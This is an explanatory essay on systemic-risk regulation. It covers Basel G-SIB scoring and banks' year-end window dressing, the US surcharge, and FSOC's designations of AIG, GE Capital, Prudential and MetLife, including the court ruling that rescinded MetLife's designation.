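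Recent movements between buckets have had little to do with size. The 2026 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only two changed buckets. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2 percent and MUFG's will fall to 1 percent. Yicai reports that the complexity indicators had the largest effect on changes in scores. The FSB (2025) gave a similar explanation a year earlier, when Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved up and Deutsche Bank moved down. Size could still account for most of a bank's score, because it changes slowly and so would cause few moves, whereas a derivatives book can change a great deal in a year.

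Size matters in the comparison between countries. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) reports that Chinese banks' combined score passed that of US banks for the first time in 2026, as US banks' scores for size and substitutability fell. Because the scores are based on shares of a total, US banks' scores can fall even while those banks grow, if banks elsewhere grow faster.

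None of this tests the score against actual failures, of which there have been very few. The best recent test is March 2023, when Credit Suisse, which was on the list, came close to collapse and the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS with public guarantees. Credit Suisse belonged on the list, since governments would not risk its failure, but the surcharge did not keep it out of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which US officials treated as systemic that same month, were not on the list, and a score based on each bank's share of global business was unlikely to put them there.

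### Shrinking at the end of the year

Ten of the thirteen indicators, which together carry about 87 percent of the weight, are amounts a bank holds at a point in time. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are totals for the year. When the Committee takes the ten from year-end accounts, a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days around that date, a practice regulators call window dressing.

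A bank just above the lower edge of a bucket can benefit from a small cut in its score. For example, a bank with an overall score of 235 and a complexity score of 300 needs to lose six points to drop into bucket 1, which it can do by cutting its complexity indicators by about 10 percent. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, this would reduce its required equity by $5 billion. The Committee publishes the sample totals so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores, but the totals also help a bank work out how much it has to cut. Because scores depend on each bank's share of these totals, when some banks shrink at year-end, the totals fall and the scores of banks that did nothing rise.

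For years it was hard to tell how much window dressing banks did. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* explains that most banks' financial years end at the same time, so ordinary seasonal changes could account for some of the year-end shrinkage. The Basel Committee's research attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed among G-SIBs to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The adjustments were particularly large in derivatives.

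There is similar evidence from repo, which is short-term borrowing and lending against securities. *Basel III Endgame*, by the consultancy Onepoint, summarizes work from the European Central Bank that found a 25 percent fall in G-SIBs' repo volumes at year-end. In Onepoint's account, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, found that G-SIBs close to a bucket threshold cut their repo business in the last four days of the year, and cut only the positions that appear on the balance sheet. A holiday lull might explain part of the year-end fall, but it would not easily explain this second finding, because it ought to affect banks far from a threshold too, along with positions that do not count toward the score.

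Window dressing can also harm other firms, because those that rely on repo for cash may lose several of their largest lenders at once. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called the practice "unacceptable" and warned that it could disrupt markets. Its main proposal was to replace year-end figures with averages over the year. The Committee considered using quarterly, monthly or daily figures, and The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"* reports that the Committee saw advantages in daily averaging as the default.

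Using daily averages would make it harder for banks to lower their scores with temporary year-end cuts. A bank that cuts its repo by 25 percent for the last four days of December lowers its year-end figure by 25 percent but its daily average by less than 0.3 percent. To lower the average by 25 percent, it would have to be smaller all year, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage. Averages of quarter-end figures would be cheaper to report but would leave banks with four dates to prepare for.

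Industry groups were less convinced that there was a problem. In a joint response, GFMA, a trade association for global financial firms, and two other groups referred to "perceived" window dressing and asked national regulators to wait until the Basel process ended before settling their own approach to averaging. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments against window dressing on October 16, along with a consultation on the scoring method.

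Banks with exposures above €200 billion must currently disclose their indicators even if they are outside the main sample and receive no score. Raising the threshold to €350 billion, a change under discussion, would spare 24 of them and cut that group by 60 percent, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*. The change would save those banks some work but give regulators less information about the banks most likely to enter the sample next.

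### The US surcharge

The United States uses the Basel score to decide which of its banks are G-SIBs. The Fed's rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes federal regulations, has the same cut-off of 130. It then requires a second calculation, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, and each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Reliance on wholesale funding is one indication of how vulnerable a bank is to a run, so the US method gives a little weight to the probability of failure, which the Basel score leaves out.

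The second calculation also multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed coefficients, which the Fed derived from global totals for 2012 and 2013, whereas the Basel method uses the bank's current share of global totals. A US bank's second score therefore rises as its balance sheet grows, even if its share of global business stays the same. The same upward drift affects the US asset thresholds, and it helps to explain why the two sets of surcharges have diverged. Six of the eight US G-SIBs now have a higher surcharge under the US rules than under the Basel method, and the gap is the widest on record, according to *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026).

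The Fed's planned changes could narrow that gap. They also include averaging, which Onepoint expects to end the year-end reductions. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed expected to complete the new surcharge framework soon, but according to EconoTimes, the Fed gave no date.

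## AIG, GE Capital and Prudential: the first nonbank designations

FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) contains the rule and guidance under which the Council made all four of its designations. The Council used a few simple thresholds to pick out firms for review and left the final decision to judgment. It considered and rejected a formula that weighted several measures by importance, similar to the one the Basel Committee uses to rank banks. The Council thought fixed thresholds would be easier for outsiders to check and would depend less on subjective assumptions. The thresholds remained the first stage of review until December 2019, when the Council adopted new guidance without them.

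### Stage 1: six thresholds

A firm moved past stage 1 if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and reached at least one of five other thresholds. The table applies all six thresholds to two invented firms.

| Measure | Threshold | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets | $50 billion | $60 billion | $45 billion |
| Credit default swaps written on the firm | $30 billion | None | None |
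| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total debt | $20 billion | $22 billion | $40 billion |
| Leverage (assets to equity) | 15 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| Debt due within a year, as a share of assets | 10% | 4% | 50% |

Credit default swaps on a firm pay out if that firm defaults, so a large total suggests that many institutions would be affected by its failure. Derivative liabilities are the amount the firm would currently owe on derivative contracts that have lost value for it.

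Firm A passes because it has more than $50 billion in assets and slightly more than $20 billion of debt. Yet it looks fairly safe, since its assets would have to lose a sixth of their value to wipe out its $10 billion of equity, and little of its debt falls due soon. Firm B has only $1.8 billion of equity, so a 4 percent loss on its assets would make it insolvent, and it must refinance half its balance sheet within a year. It exceeds three of the five other thresholds but does not pass, because its assets are $5 billion short of the $50 billion required regardless of leverage.

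Putting size first makes some sense under the distress standard, which concerns the damage a failure would do. If Firm B collapsed, its creditors would lose at most about $43 billion, and probably much less. But the Council took the $50 billion figure from the threshold Congress had set for banks, and nothing suggests that nonbank failures become dangerous at that size.

IndyMac, a mortgage lender that failed in July 2008, is a real example of Firm B. The Council defended its 15-to-1 leverage threshold partly by saying that, in historical testing, it would have identified IndyMac. But IndyMac had only about $32 billion in assets, so it would have fallen below the size threshold and never reached stage 2.

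The Council kept the right to review any firm, whatever its numbers, so Firm B could not count on avoiding it. But someone would have had to notice the firm first, and the Council admitted that it had less data on hedge funds and private equity firms. It also acknowledged that the derivatives measure showed only current exposure. AIG's swaps on mortgage securities would have added little to that measure in 2006, before the securities lost value, but AIG would still have met the thresholds because of its size and debt.

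The guidance did not index the dollar thresholds to inflation or economic growth, although many commenters had wanted it to. The Council planned instead to review the thresholds at least every five years, because it thought automatic increases could raise them to levels unrelated to risk.

### Stages 2 and 3: six categories

In stage 2, Council staff studied each firm using mainly public information and data that other regulators already held. In stage 3, the Council notified the firm and collected confidential information, such as funding details and positions with trading partners. Staff also examined how hard it would be to wind up the firm in bankruptcy. If the Council then voted for a proposed designation, the firm could ask for a hearing before a final vote.

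The Council grouped the Dodd-Frank Act's considerations into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability, which are also categories in the Basel score, concerned the impact of a firm's failure. Leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulatory scrutiny concerned its vulnerability, or how likely it was to get into trouble. Liquidity risk included maturity mismatch, which arises when a firm funds long-term assets with debt it must repay sooner.

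This framework covered more than the Basel score because it included vulnerability. It was also less precise, since the guidance did not weight the categories or explain how much low vulnerability could count in a firm's favor. The distress standard already assumed the firm was in trouble, and the guidance also assumed a weak economy and wider financial stress. A well-run firm could reasonably object that the analysis disregarded its strengths from the start.

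GAO found in a 2014 audit that fewer than 50 firms passed stage 1 in June 2012. By September 2014, the Council had begun stage 2 reviews of 14 firms. Of these, it had designated three, proposed to designate MetLife and dropped five. Four were still under review, and one had left the process because it fell below the stage 1 thresholds partway through its review.

In the later stages, staff dealt with one firm 20 times in a year and considered more than 200 data submissions from it. The Council borrowed its analysts from member agencies, and two of the four firms that reached stage 3 told GAO that some of those analysts had limited expertise in the firms' industries. GAO criticized the Council for using only the distress standard, which could miss a healthy firm whose activities were dangerous.

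### The votes in 2013

The Council proposed its first designations in June 2013. AIG and GE Capital did not contest theirs, and the Council finalized both on July 8. The vote on AIG was unanimous. FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding General Electric Capital Corporation, Inc* (2013) records nine votes in favor and none against, with the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission recused.

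The case for designating AIG was the easiest to make after 2008. The Council relied mainly on the exposure channel, which runs through AIG's creditors and trading partners, and the asset liquidation channel, because AIG might have to sell investments quickly if many customers cashed in their policies. It also considered AIG's large role in some kinds of commercial insurance.

Prudential asked for a hearing, but FSOC voted seven to two on September 19, 2013, to designate it (*Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc*, 2013). The U.S. Treasury Department stressed that the designation was not a finding that Prudential was currently in distress. FSOC again relied on the exposure and asset liquidation channels. Its main scenario was a run in which millions of customers withdrew money from life insurance policies, forcing Prudential to sell assets and perhaps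 frightening the customers of other insurers.

Roy Woodall, the Council's independent insurance expert, voted against designating Prudential. He accepted that the company's failure would be a significant market event, but objected that the Council had not identified a single institution that the failure would seriously weaken. The Council had added up many small exposures and concluded that the total was dangerous. Woodall argued that this reasoning would make any nonbank above a certain size a threat, although the Council had said that size alone was not the test.

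The objection is serious because small losses spread over many firms can matter if those firms are already weak, and the guidance told the Council to assume a bad economy. But the Council still needed to show that the losses would put at least one firm in financial trouble.

Woodall was also unconvinced by the run scenario. Life insurers had suffered runs before, but none at the scale or speed the Council assumed. Customers differ in age, health and the penalties they would pay for withdrawing, so they are unlikely to all leave together. Edward DeMarco, the acting director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, also voted no. He pointed out that insurers can delay some payments and that withdrawals had stayed contained even at the height of the 2008 crisis. He thought that if the Council was worried about particular insurance products, it should use its section 120 power to recommend rules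 for them. According to GAO, DeMarco's agency had helped lead the stage 3 review of Prudential.

State insurance regulators were also angry. Jim Donelon, the president of their national association, said the decision showed "fundamental gaps" in the Council's understanding of insurance (Carrier Management, 2013). Donelon had a stake in the decision, because designation implied that state supervision was not enough. But AIG's history partly supports the dissenters, since the company lost its cash through swaps and securities lending, and policyholders had not started the run.

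### GE Capital's way out

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric. It lent to 57 million American consumers and hundreds of thousands of businesses, and it leased aircraft. At the end of 2012 it had $549 billion in assets, more than most banks, but deposits supplied only about a tenth of its funding.

The Council was most concerned about GE Capital's commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors without collateral. GE Capital was the largest issuer in the United States, with $43 billion outstanding, and had relied on government support to keep borrowing during the 2008 crisis. Money market funds held much of its paper. If GE Capital defaulted, shares in some of those funds could fall below the $1 that investors expected to get back, and investors might then pull their money from other funds too. The funds would stop buying commercial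 paper, and banks that borrowed in the same market would lose some of their funding.

This exposure channel was directly linked to the asset liquidation channel. A lender that cannot replace its maturing debt has to sell assets or stop lending. GE Capital owned the same kinds of loans as the largest banks, so its forced sales would have lowered the value of the banks' holdings. The critical service channel mattered less, and mainly concerned the mid-sized companies and aircraft buyers that relied on GE Capital for credit.

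On April 10, 2015, GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and keep the parts that helped sell GE's industrial products. The figures below come from FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016). The later column shows figures for the end of 2015, adjusted for deals that GE Capital completed by April 2016.

| Billions of dollars | End of 2012 | After the sales | Change |
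| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total assets | 549 | 265 | −52% |
| Loans and leases | 277 | 72 | −74% |
| Loans to consumers | 72 | 4 | −95% |
| Short-term funding | 98 | 14 | −86% |
| Commercial paper | 43 | 5 | −88% |
| Deposits | 47 | 9 | −80% |
| Cash and other highly liquid assets | 57 | 77 | +35% |

GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion of assets in all. The largest single piece was Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets, which became an independent company. Sales of commercial lending and leasing businesses accounted for another $99 billion, and commercial real estate for $50 billion.

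The change in funding mattered more than the fall in total assets. By the end of 2015, no money market fund held GE Capital's commercial paper, so the chain of losses that the Council had described in 2013 could no longer start there. GE Capital's cash and liquid securities also exceeded its debt due within a year. Its ratio of assets to equity was around 7 to 1 both before and after these changes, and had never come near the stage 1 leverage threshold.

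GE also guaranteed or took over almost all of GE Capital's debt, which protected creditors as long as GE stayed healthy. GE Capital replaced its credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single $42 billion line from GE. But GE had its own lines with 44 institutions, so a crisis at GE Capital could still have drained cash from banks indirectly. The Council acknowledged this and also warned that GE Capital remained complex and might be hard to wind up.

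On June 28, 2016, the Council voted unanimously to end GE Capital's designation (Lofchie, *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*). GE Capital's assets were still more than five times the stage 1 threshold, and it still had over $100 billion of long-term debt. If the Council had relied only on the stage 1 thresholds, GE Capital would have remained under Federal Reserve supervision.

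A partial test of GE Capital's release came in January 2018, when GE disclosed that an old insurance business inside GE Capital needed about $15 billion in extra reserves. GE's shareholders suffered badly, but the problem did not spread through the financial system. This fits the Council's conclusion, although the loss emerged slowly and in calm markets, so it was much less dangerous than a sudden loss of funding in a crisis.

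### AIG and the end of its designation

The Council ended AIG's designation in September 2017, over the opposition of three members. It cited AIG's smaller debts and derivatives positions and the sale of its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses. It had also re-examined how policyholders behave under stress and now considered a damaging run less likely.

AIG had changed greatly since the crisis, but mostly before its designation. Its assets fell from about $1 trillion in 2007 to about $550 billion at the end of 2012, largely because it was selling businesses to repay its rescue. Over the next four years, they fell only to about $500 billion. Designation did give some shareholders another argument for breaking up the company. In 2015, the investor Carl Icahn urged AIG to split into three companies to escape the extra regulation, but management refused.

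### Prudential, and a change of mind at the Council

Prudential did not shrink. In November 2014, Council staff recommended keeping the company's designation, and the Council did so, according to FSOC minutes. In October 2018, the Council voted unanimously to rescind it, according to the National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation*.

According to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds SIFI Determination from Prudential Financial*, Prudential had argued that the company and its environment had changed, and that the Council had overestimated withdrawals and the resulting fire sale. The Council largely accepted these arguments. It concluded from new analysis that Prudential's asset sales would do less damage than it had thought in 2013, and it gave weight to New Jersey's supervision of the whole group. Prudential said the decision confirmed that it had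 "never met the standard for designation".

In an essay that year, Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Federal Reserve lawyer, called the release unwise and illegal. He objected that Prudential had not reduced its risk to the financial system in the way GE Capital had. In their 2019 article, Kress and colleagues described the release as part of a wider retreat from designation that began in think tanks and the financial industry and became Treasury policy in 2017, after Donald Trump's election. They warned that abandoning designation would leave the country open to nonbank failures like those of 2008.

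The lack of change at Prudential is the strongest part of the criticism, but it does not prove that the 2018 decision was wrong. If the Council had misjudged how policyholders would behave, it could properly correct the mistake without waiting for Prudential to sell anything. Two members had made much the same points about runs in 2013, before the change of administration. But the Council assessed much the same business twice under the same 2012 guidance and reached opposite conclusions, which should trouble supporters of case-by-case judgment.

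### Did designation make the firms safer?

Jacob Lew, the Treasury Secretary when the Council released GE Capital, described designation as "a two-way process". On this view, designation gives a firm a reason to reduce its risk, and the Council lifts the designation once the firm has done so. The American Action Forum, one of the critics of designation, told Congress that the Council was paying too much attention to institutions and too little to dangerous activities, and that it risked burdening the economy without any benefit.

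GE Capital is the best evidence for Lew's view. From early 2015, it met with Council staff to discuss how its planned sales would affect its risk, and GE made release from designation one aim of its plan. GE (2016) later asked for that release, arguing that GE Capital was "smaller, simpler and less interconnected".

But GE might have sold much of the business even without designation. It had been shrinking GE Capital since the crisis, and it didn't mention designation in the four main reasons it gave investors for the sales. Those reasons included high prices for the assets and the difficulty of running a large finance company on money borrowed from markets. Stricter regulation was part of that difficulty, so the second reason overlaps with designation. Designation probably made the sales larger and faster, but nobody can tell by how much.

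Some of the risk also moved to other firms, so the fall in GE Capital's assets from $549 billion to $265 billion does not mean that the risk to the system fell by half. GE Capital's remaining US deposits went to Goldman Sachs, which was already a global systemically important bank. That may still have been an improvement, since the deposits went to a firm under bank supervision and the fragile commercial paper funding disappeared.

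Both the benefits and the burden of designation are harder to identify for the two insurers. The Federal Reserve generally failed to finish stricter standards for designated nonbanks. It did complete them for GE Capital in July 2015, but AIG and Prudential never faced final capital rules of this kind. They did have to deal with Federal Reserve examiners and write plans for their own failure. That cost them money and may have improved their management, but it was much weaker regulation than Congress had intended.

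The firms also had very different chances of getting their designations removed. GE Capital could sell loans and replace its commercial paper, and the Council could measure the result. Prudential's supposed danger came from policies that customers could cash in. Those policies were so central to its business that it could hardly give them up, so its best chance was to persuade the Council that the original analysis had been wrong.

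## MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council

MetLife, a life insurer, was the last nonbank the Council designated and the only one that sued. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* because the Council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018 before a higher court had ruled.

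### The case for designating MetLife

MetLife was the largest publicly traded insurer in the United States. In September 2014 it had $909 billion in assets and $71 billion in equity, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's (2014) public explanation of its decision. About $319 billion of the assets were in separate accounts, which hold customers' investments apart from the insurer's own. Customers usually bear the losses in these accounts, although MetLife had guaranteed a minimum value on some. It paid its other claims and debts from its general account.

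The Federal Reserve supervised the whole MetLife group from 2001 until early 2013 because MetLife owned a bank. MetLife then gave up its status as a bank holding company, and no regulator had authority over the entire group. In July 2013 the Council told MetLife that the company had reached the last stage of review. Over the next 14 months, staff met with the company 12 times and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages.

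The Council used the distress standard, so it assumed that MetLife was close to insolvency and asked what would follow. It relied on the exposure and asset liquidation channels. It gave little weight to the critical service channel because it thought other insurers could take over most of MetLife's business.

For the exposure channel, the Council listed what financial firms and investors had at stake in MetLife through the capital markets.

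| Exposure to MetLife | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Funding agreements and similar borrowing | 52 |
| Securities lending | 30 |
| Long-term debt | 16 |
| Credit lines and similar facilities | 16 |
| Derivative liabilities | 5 |
| Credit default swaps written on MetLife | 4 |
| Junior subordinated debt | 3 |

These total about $126 billion. The largest item consists mainly of funding agreements, contracts under which an insurer borrows from institutional investors. MetLife had also guaranteed returns to retirement plans and other institutions.

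The analysis was most specific about commercial paper that MetLife backed with funding agreements. Money market funds held more than half of this paper at the start of 2013. The Council calculated that if MetLife defaulted on its funding-agreement securities, shares in as many as 65 funds could fall below $1, which might set off a wider run on such funds.

Under the asset liquidation channel, MetLife might have to sell corporate bonds and asset-backed securities to meet several demands for cash at once. Investors could refuse to renew about $35 billion of notes and commercial paper. Firms that had borrowed MetLife's securities could return them and ask for their $30 billion of cash back, $8 billion of it within one business day. Policyholders could withdraw about $49 billion from MetLife's US insurance companies with little or no penalty. MetLife's corporate bonds were equal to more than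 four days of average trading in that market, and its asset-backed securities were equal to more than twelve days of average trading in theirs.

MetLife could delay many policy withdrawals for up to six months, and state regulators could also halt them. The Council replied that using these powers might frighten MetLife's other creditors and the customers of other insurers. Council members had already argued over the same point in Prudential's case.

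The two sides also disagreed about what the 2008 crisis showed. Insurance Journal's *MetLife Considers Appeal of Systemic Risk Label* (2014) noted that MetLife took no bailout. But its bank borrowed from one of the Federal Reserve's emergency programs 19 times, for a total of almost $19 billion, and MetLife sold $1.6 billion of commercial paper through another. The company also raised money from private investors during the crisis, so the borrowing does not show that it would have failed without help.

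In September 2014, the Council voted nine to none to propose designating MetLife. Insurance Journal reported that Woodall, the Council's insurance expert, voted "present". After a hearing, the Council made the designation final on December 18 by nine votes to one. Woodall dissented, and the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014) record that Adam Hamm, a state insurance commissioner and nonvoting member, also opposed the designation. Woodall objected to what he called "implausible, contrived scenarios" and criticized the Council for not taking an activities-based approach to MetLife's capital markets business. MetLife quoted both complaints when it asked the court to throw out the designation.

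### Was MetLife a financial company?

Congress limited the court to deciding whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, a judge checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors, gave a rational explanation and followed its own rules, but does not decide whether MetLife was dangerous. An agency may change its rules, but under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

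MetLife first argued that the Council had no power over it. Section 113 applies to companies "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, meaning that these activities make up at least 85 percent of either their revenue or their assets. The Act takes its definition of financial activities from banking law, which refers to insuring people "in any State" and to investments made under "relevant State law". MetLife read those words to exclude its foreign business, which made up more than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenue. On this reading, it fell below the 85 percent threshold on both measures.

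The Council called the argument disingenuous. MetLife had told the Federal Reserve in 2000 that the vast majority of its subsidiaries, including some foreign ones, did financial business. It was seeking a legal status that depended on this. In 2010 the Federal Reserve approved MetLife's purchase of American Life Insurance Company on the same understanding, although only 2 percent of that insurer's revenue came from the United States.

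Collyer rejected MetLife's argument. MetLife had changed it between its complaint and its briefs and had never presented the new version to the Council, so she treated it as waived. She also thought it was wrong, because the assets test counts anything "related to" financial activities, and foreign insurance subsidiaries easily meet that description. If she had ruled the other way, a large insurer could have avoided designation by expanding abroad.

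### Vulnerability and likelihood

Three of the six categories in the Council's 2012 guidance (leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation) concerned a company's vulnerability to distress. MetLife argued that the Council had promised to assess the company's vulnerability but had not done so.

The Council wrote in its full explanation to MetLife that all six categories served to assess the effects of distress. Its lawyers told Collyer that this had always been its position. They argued that the same features make a company vulnerable and make its distress dangerous to others. For example, heavy short-term borrowing makes a run more likely and forces faster asset sales once a run begins. They added that neither the Act nor the guidance required the Council to estimate the likelihood of distress, which is different from assessing vulnerability.

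Collyer found that the Council had undeniably changed its position. She rejected the distinction between vulnerability and likelihood, pointing to a sentence in the guidance that described highly leveraged, thinly regulated companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable to financial distress". At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that even if the Council had changed its position, it had explained why: an estimate of likelihood would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer replied that the Council could hardly have explained a change it still denied making, and that it had used that phrase in a dispute about the Act.

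Judge Collyer was right about the inconsistency, but a company's vulnerability is different from its likelihood of failing. The sentence she relied on says that certain companies are likely to be vulnerable, not that the Council will estimate how likely they are to fail. Excluding its separate accounts, MetLife had about $589 billion in assets and $71 billion in equity, so a loss of about 12 percent on those assets would have made it insolvent. The Council could calculate that measure of vulnerability without estimating how likely such a loss was.

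The Council had much of the material it needed to assess MetLife's vulnerability. It had found that MetLife's leverage was among the highest of its peers and had closely studied the company's short-term borrowing. It could have presented this as a judgment on vulnerability without giving a probability of distress. Instead, it insisted that the guidance called for no separate judgment, which made the case much easier for MetLife to win.

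### From exposures to a threat

The guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of financial markets severe enough to inflict "significant damage on the broader economy". MetLife complained that the Council had never estimated anyone's losses and so could not know whether the damage would be significant.

The Council had used gross exposures, the full amounts at stake before subtracting collateral or anything creditors might recover. These can be much larger than the losses creditors would bear. In securities lending, for example, MetLife generally took $102 in cash for every $100 of securities it lent. If it failed to return the cash, the borrower could keep the securities and would lose about $2. On $30 billion of cash collateral, the direct loss would be about $600 million, provided the securities kept their value.

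MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from the total. The Council refused, reasoning that even a fully secured creditor can push down prices for everyone else by selling its collateral quickly. In its view, collateral reduced the danger in the exposure channel only by increasing it in the asset liquidation channel. It also said that gross figures helped measure how interconnected MetLife was and compare it with other firms. In the 2015 brief quoted by InsuranceNewsNet's *DOJ Argues MetLife Reversal Would Undermine SIFI Mission* (2015), the government stressed that the Council had relied on detailed financial analysis and its own expertise.

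The Council's point about forced sales is economically sound, and AIG's collapse is a good example of it. But Collyer objected that the Council had not quantified the danger in either channel, writing that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction." If collateral moved the risk from exposures to forced sales, she wrote, it would have been logical to drop the exposure channel, but the Council kept both and described each in equally dire terms. It repeatedly wrote that some group "could suffer losses", without saying how large the losses would be, which firms would have to sell assets or how markets would then break down.

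This is the most convincing part of her opinion. Gross exposures grow with a company's balance sheet, so relying on them amounts to setting an unstated size threshold, much as Woodall had objected in Prudential's case. Paul Schott Stevens, then head of the mutual fund industry's trade association, raised that objection in 2015 in written answers printed in *Senate Hearing 114-58*. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew replied in the same record that the Council had considered all ten of the Act's specific factors. He was right, but considering a factor does not show how it would lead to a crisis.

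Collyer passed over the best evidence against her conclusion. In citing 65 money market funds, the Council identified a group of investors, a specific kind of damage to them, and a reason it might spread. This was not a full prediction, because the public explanation contained no estimate of how much money investors would then withdraw or how far lending would fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission had also tightened its rules for some of these funds in July 2014.

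Judge Collyer suggested that the Council's reasoning might have suited the Act's other ground for designation, under which the nature, size or interconnectedness of a company's activities can itself pose the threat. But the Council had chosen the distress standard, which required it to connect MetLife's distress to damage in the wider economy.

### The cost of designation

The Council had deliberately not considered what designation would cost MetLife, reasoning that no law required it to weigh costs and benefits. In June 2015, while the case was under way, the Supreme Court decided *Michigan v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA had estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year but treated that cost as irrelevant to whether to regulate at all. The Court held that an agency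 cannot reasonably call a regulation appropriate while ignoring its cost.

Section 113 does not contain the phrase "appropriate and necessary", so Collyer relied on the last consideration on its list, which covers any other "risk-related factors" that the Council "deems appropriate". She reasoned that costs to MetLife were related to risk because the relevant risks include MetLife getting into trouble, and billions of dollars in new costs might weaken the company. MetLife had made this argument, and the Council had never responded to it.

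The Council also argued that Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis in other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, so its silence in section 113 looked intentional. It added that the real costs would come from the Federal Reserve's standards for designated insurers, which did not exist yet. Collyer noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments in *Michigan*. An agency that has declared cost irrelevant cannot later defend itself by saying it would consider cost at the next stage. She also objected that the Council had relied on the benefits of the unwritten standards while ignoring their costs.

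That last criticism is fair, but her reading of the Act is open to doubt. The EPA had to find that regulation itself was appropriate, whereas in section 113 "appropriate" describes extra factors that the Council may choose to add. A clause that lets an agency add factors is an odd basis for requiring it to consider a particular one. Her reasoning about vulnerability would also cover only costs large enough to weaken MetLife, so it does not obviously support her broader view that the Council had to know whether designation would do more harm than good.

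Some evidence suggested that the costs would be large. At its hearing in November 2014, MetLife told the Council in confidence that it had hired a firm to study the effects of designation and the options for breaking up the company. In January 2016 it announced a plan to separate much of its US retail business, citing the burden of designation as one reason. The law firm Perkins Coie observed that the stock market's response to Collyer's order was consistent with MetLife's claim that designation would cost it billions of dollars in value.

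A fall in MetLife's share price is a cost to its shareholders, but a full analysis would also count the effects on others. If stricter rules made MetLife hold more capital, its shareholders could lose while everyone exposed to the company became safer. It is also unclear whether a breakup would be a harm. MetLife counted it as one, but supporters of designation welcomed much the same result at GE Capital.

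### What the ruling left open

Collyer announced her decision on March 30, 2016, in a two-page order. The court unsealed the opinion explaining it eight days later, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). Under the Act she could only dismiss the suit or order the Council to rescind the designation, so she could not leave the designation in place while the Council wrote a better explanation.

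The ruling left the Council free to designate MetLife again. The judge did not find that the company was safe, or hold that the Act itself requires an assessment of vulnerability. She accepted that the Council could interpret the Act, but it had done so in its guidance, and MetLife had relied on that for years. The Council could therefore meet her first two objections by openly changing the guidance, as it later did. Her ruling on cost was a greater obstacle because it rested on the Act, which only Congress can change.

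Collyer did not rule on MetLife's remaining arguments because she had already found enough grounds to rescind the designation. Those arguments included claims that the Council had assumed "the utter ineffectiveness of state regulators" and that it should have considered an activities-based approach instead.

At the meeting where it designated MetLife, the Council also voted unanimously to ask the public about risks from asset managers' "products and activities". MetLife said that the Council had already embraced an activities-based approach for asset managers and should do the same for insurers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief supporting MetLife, argued that the Council had acted improperly by not considering this alternative. The American Action Forum also contrasted the Council's treatment of the two industries.

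The Council had a reasonable basis for treating MetLife differently from asset managers. An asset manager's clients bear the losses on their own investments, while MetLife owed its policyholders and lenders fixed amounts whatever happened to its assets. That distinction is weaker for the $319 billion in separate accounts, where MetLife's business looked more like asset management. It also does not explain why the Council could not have recommended that regulators tighten the rules for particular products, such as funding agreements or securities lending, at every insurer offering them. Woodall wanted that question answered, but the court never answered it. In 2019, under a new administration, the Council voluntarily adopted an activities-based approach.

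### Should the Council have to estimate the likelihood of distress?

Jonathan Macey (2015), a Yale law professor, told Congress that risk is by definition about probability. He criticized the Council for refusing to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely for MetLife or any other insurer. In his view, a regulator that ignores probability cannot tell which dangers are plausible.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several quantities as one. The harm to expect from a company in a given year is roughly:

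expected harm = chance of distress × chance that distress causes a crisis × cost of the crisis

Under the distress standard, the Council assumes that the company is in trouble and asks what would happen next. It can therefore reasonably decline to predict whether MetLife will fail, but it still has to show that MetLife's failure could plausibly damage the economy. Macey's criticism and Collyer's ruling are both much stronger when applied to the damage from a failure than to its likelihood.

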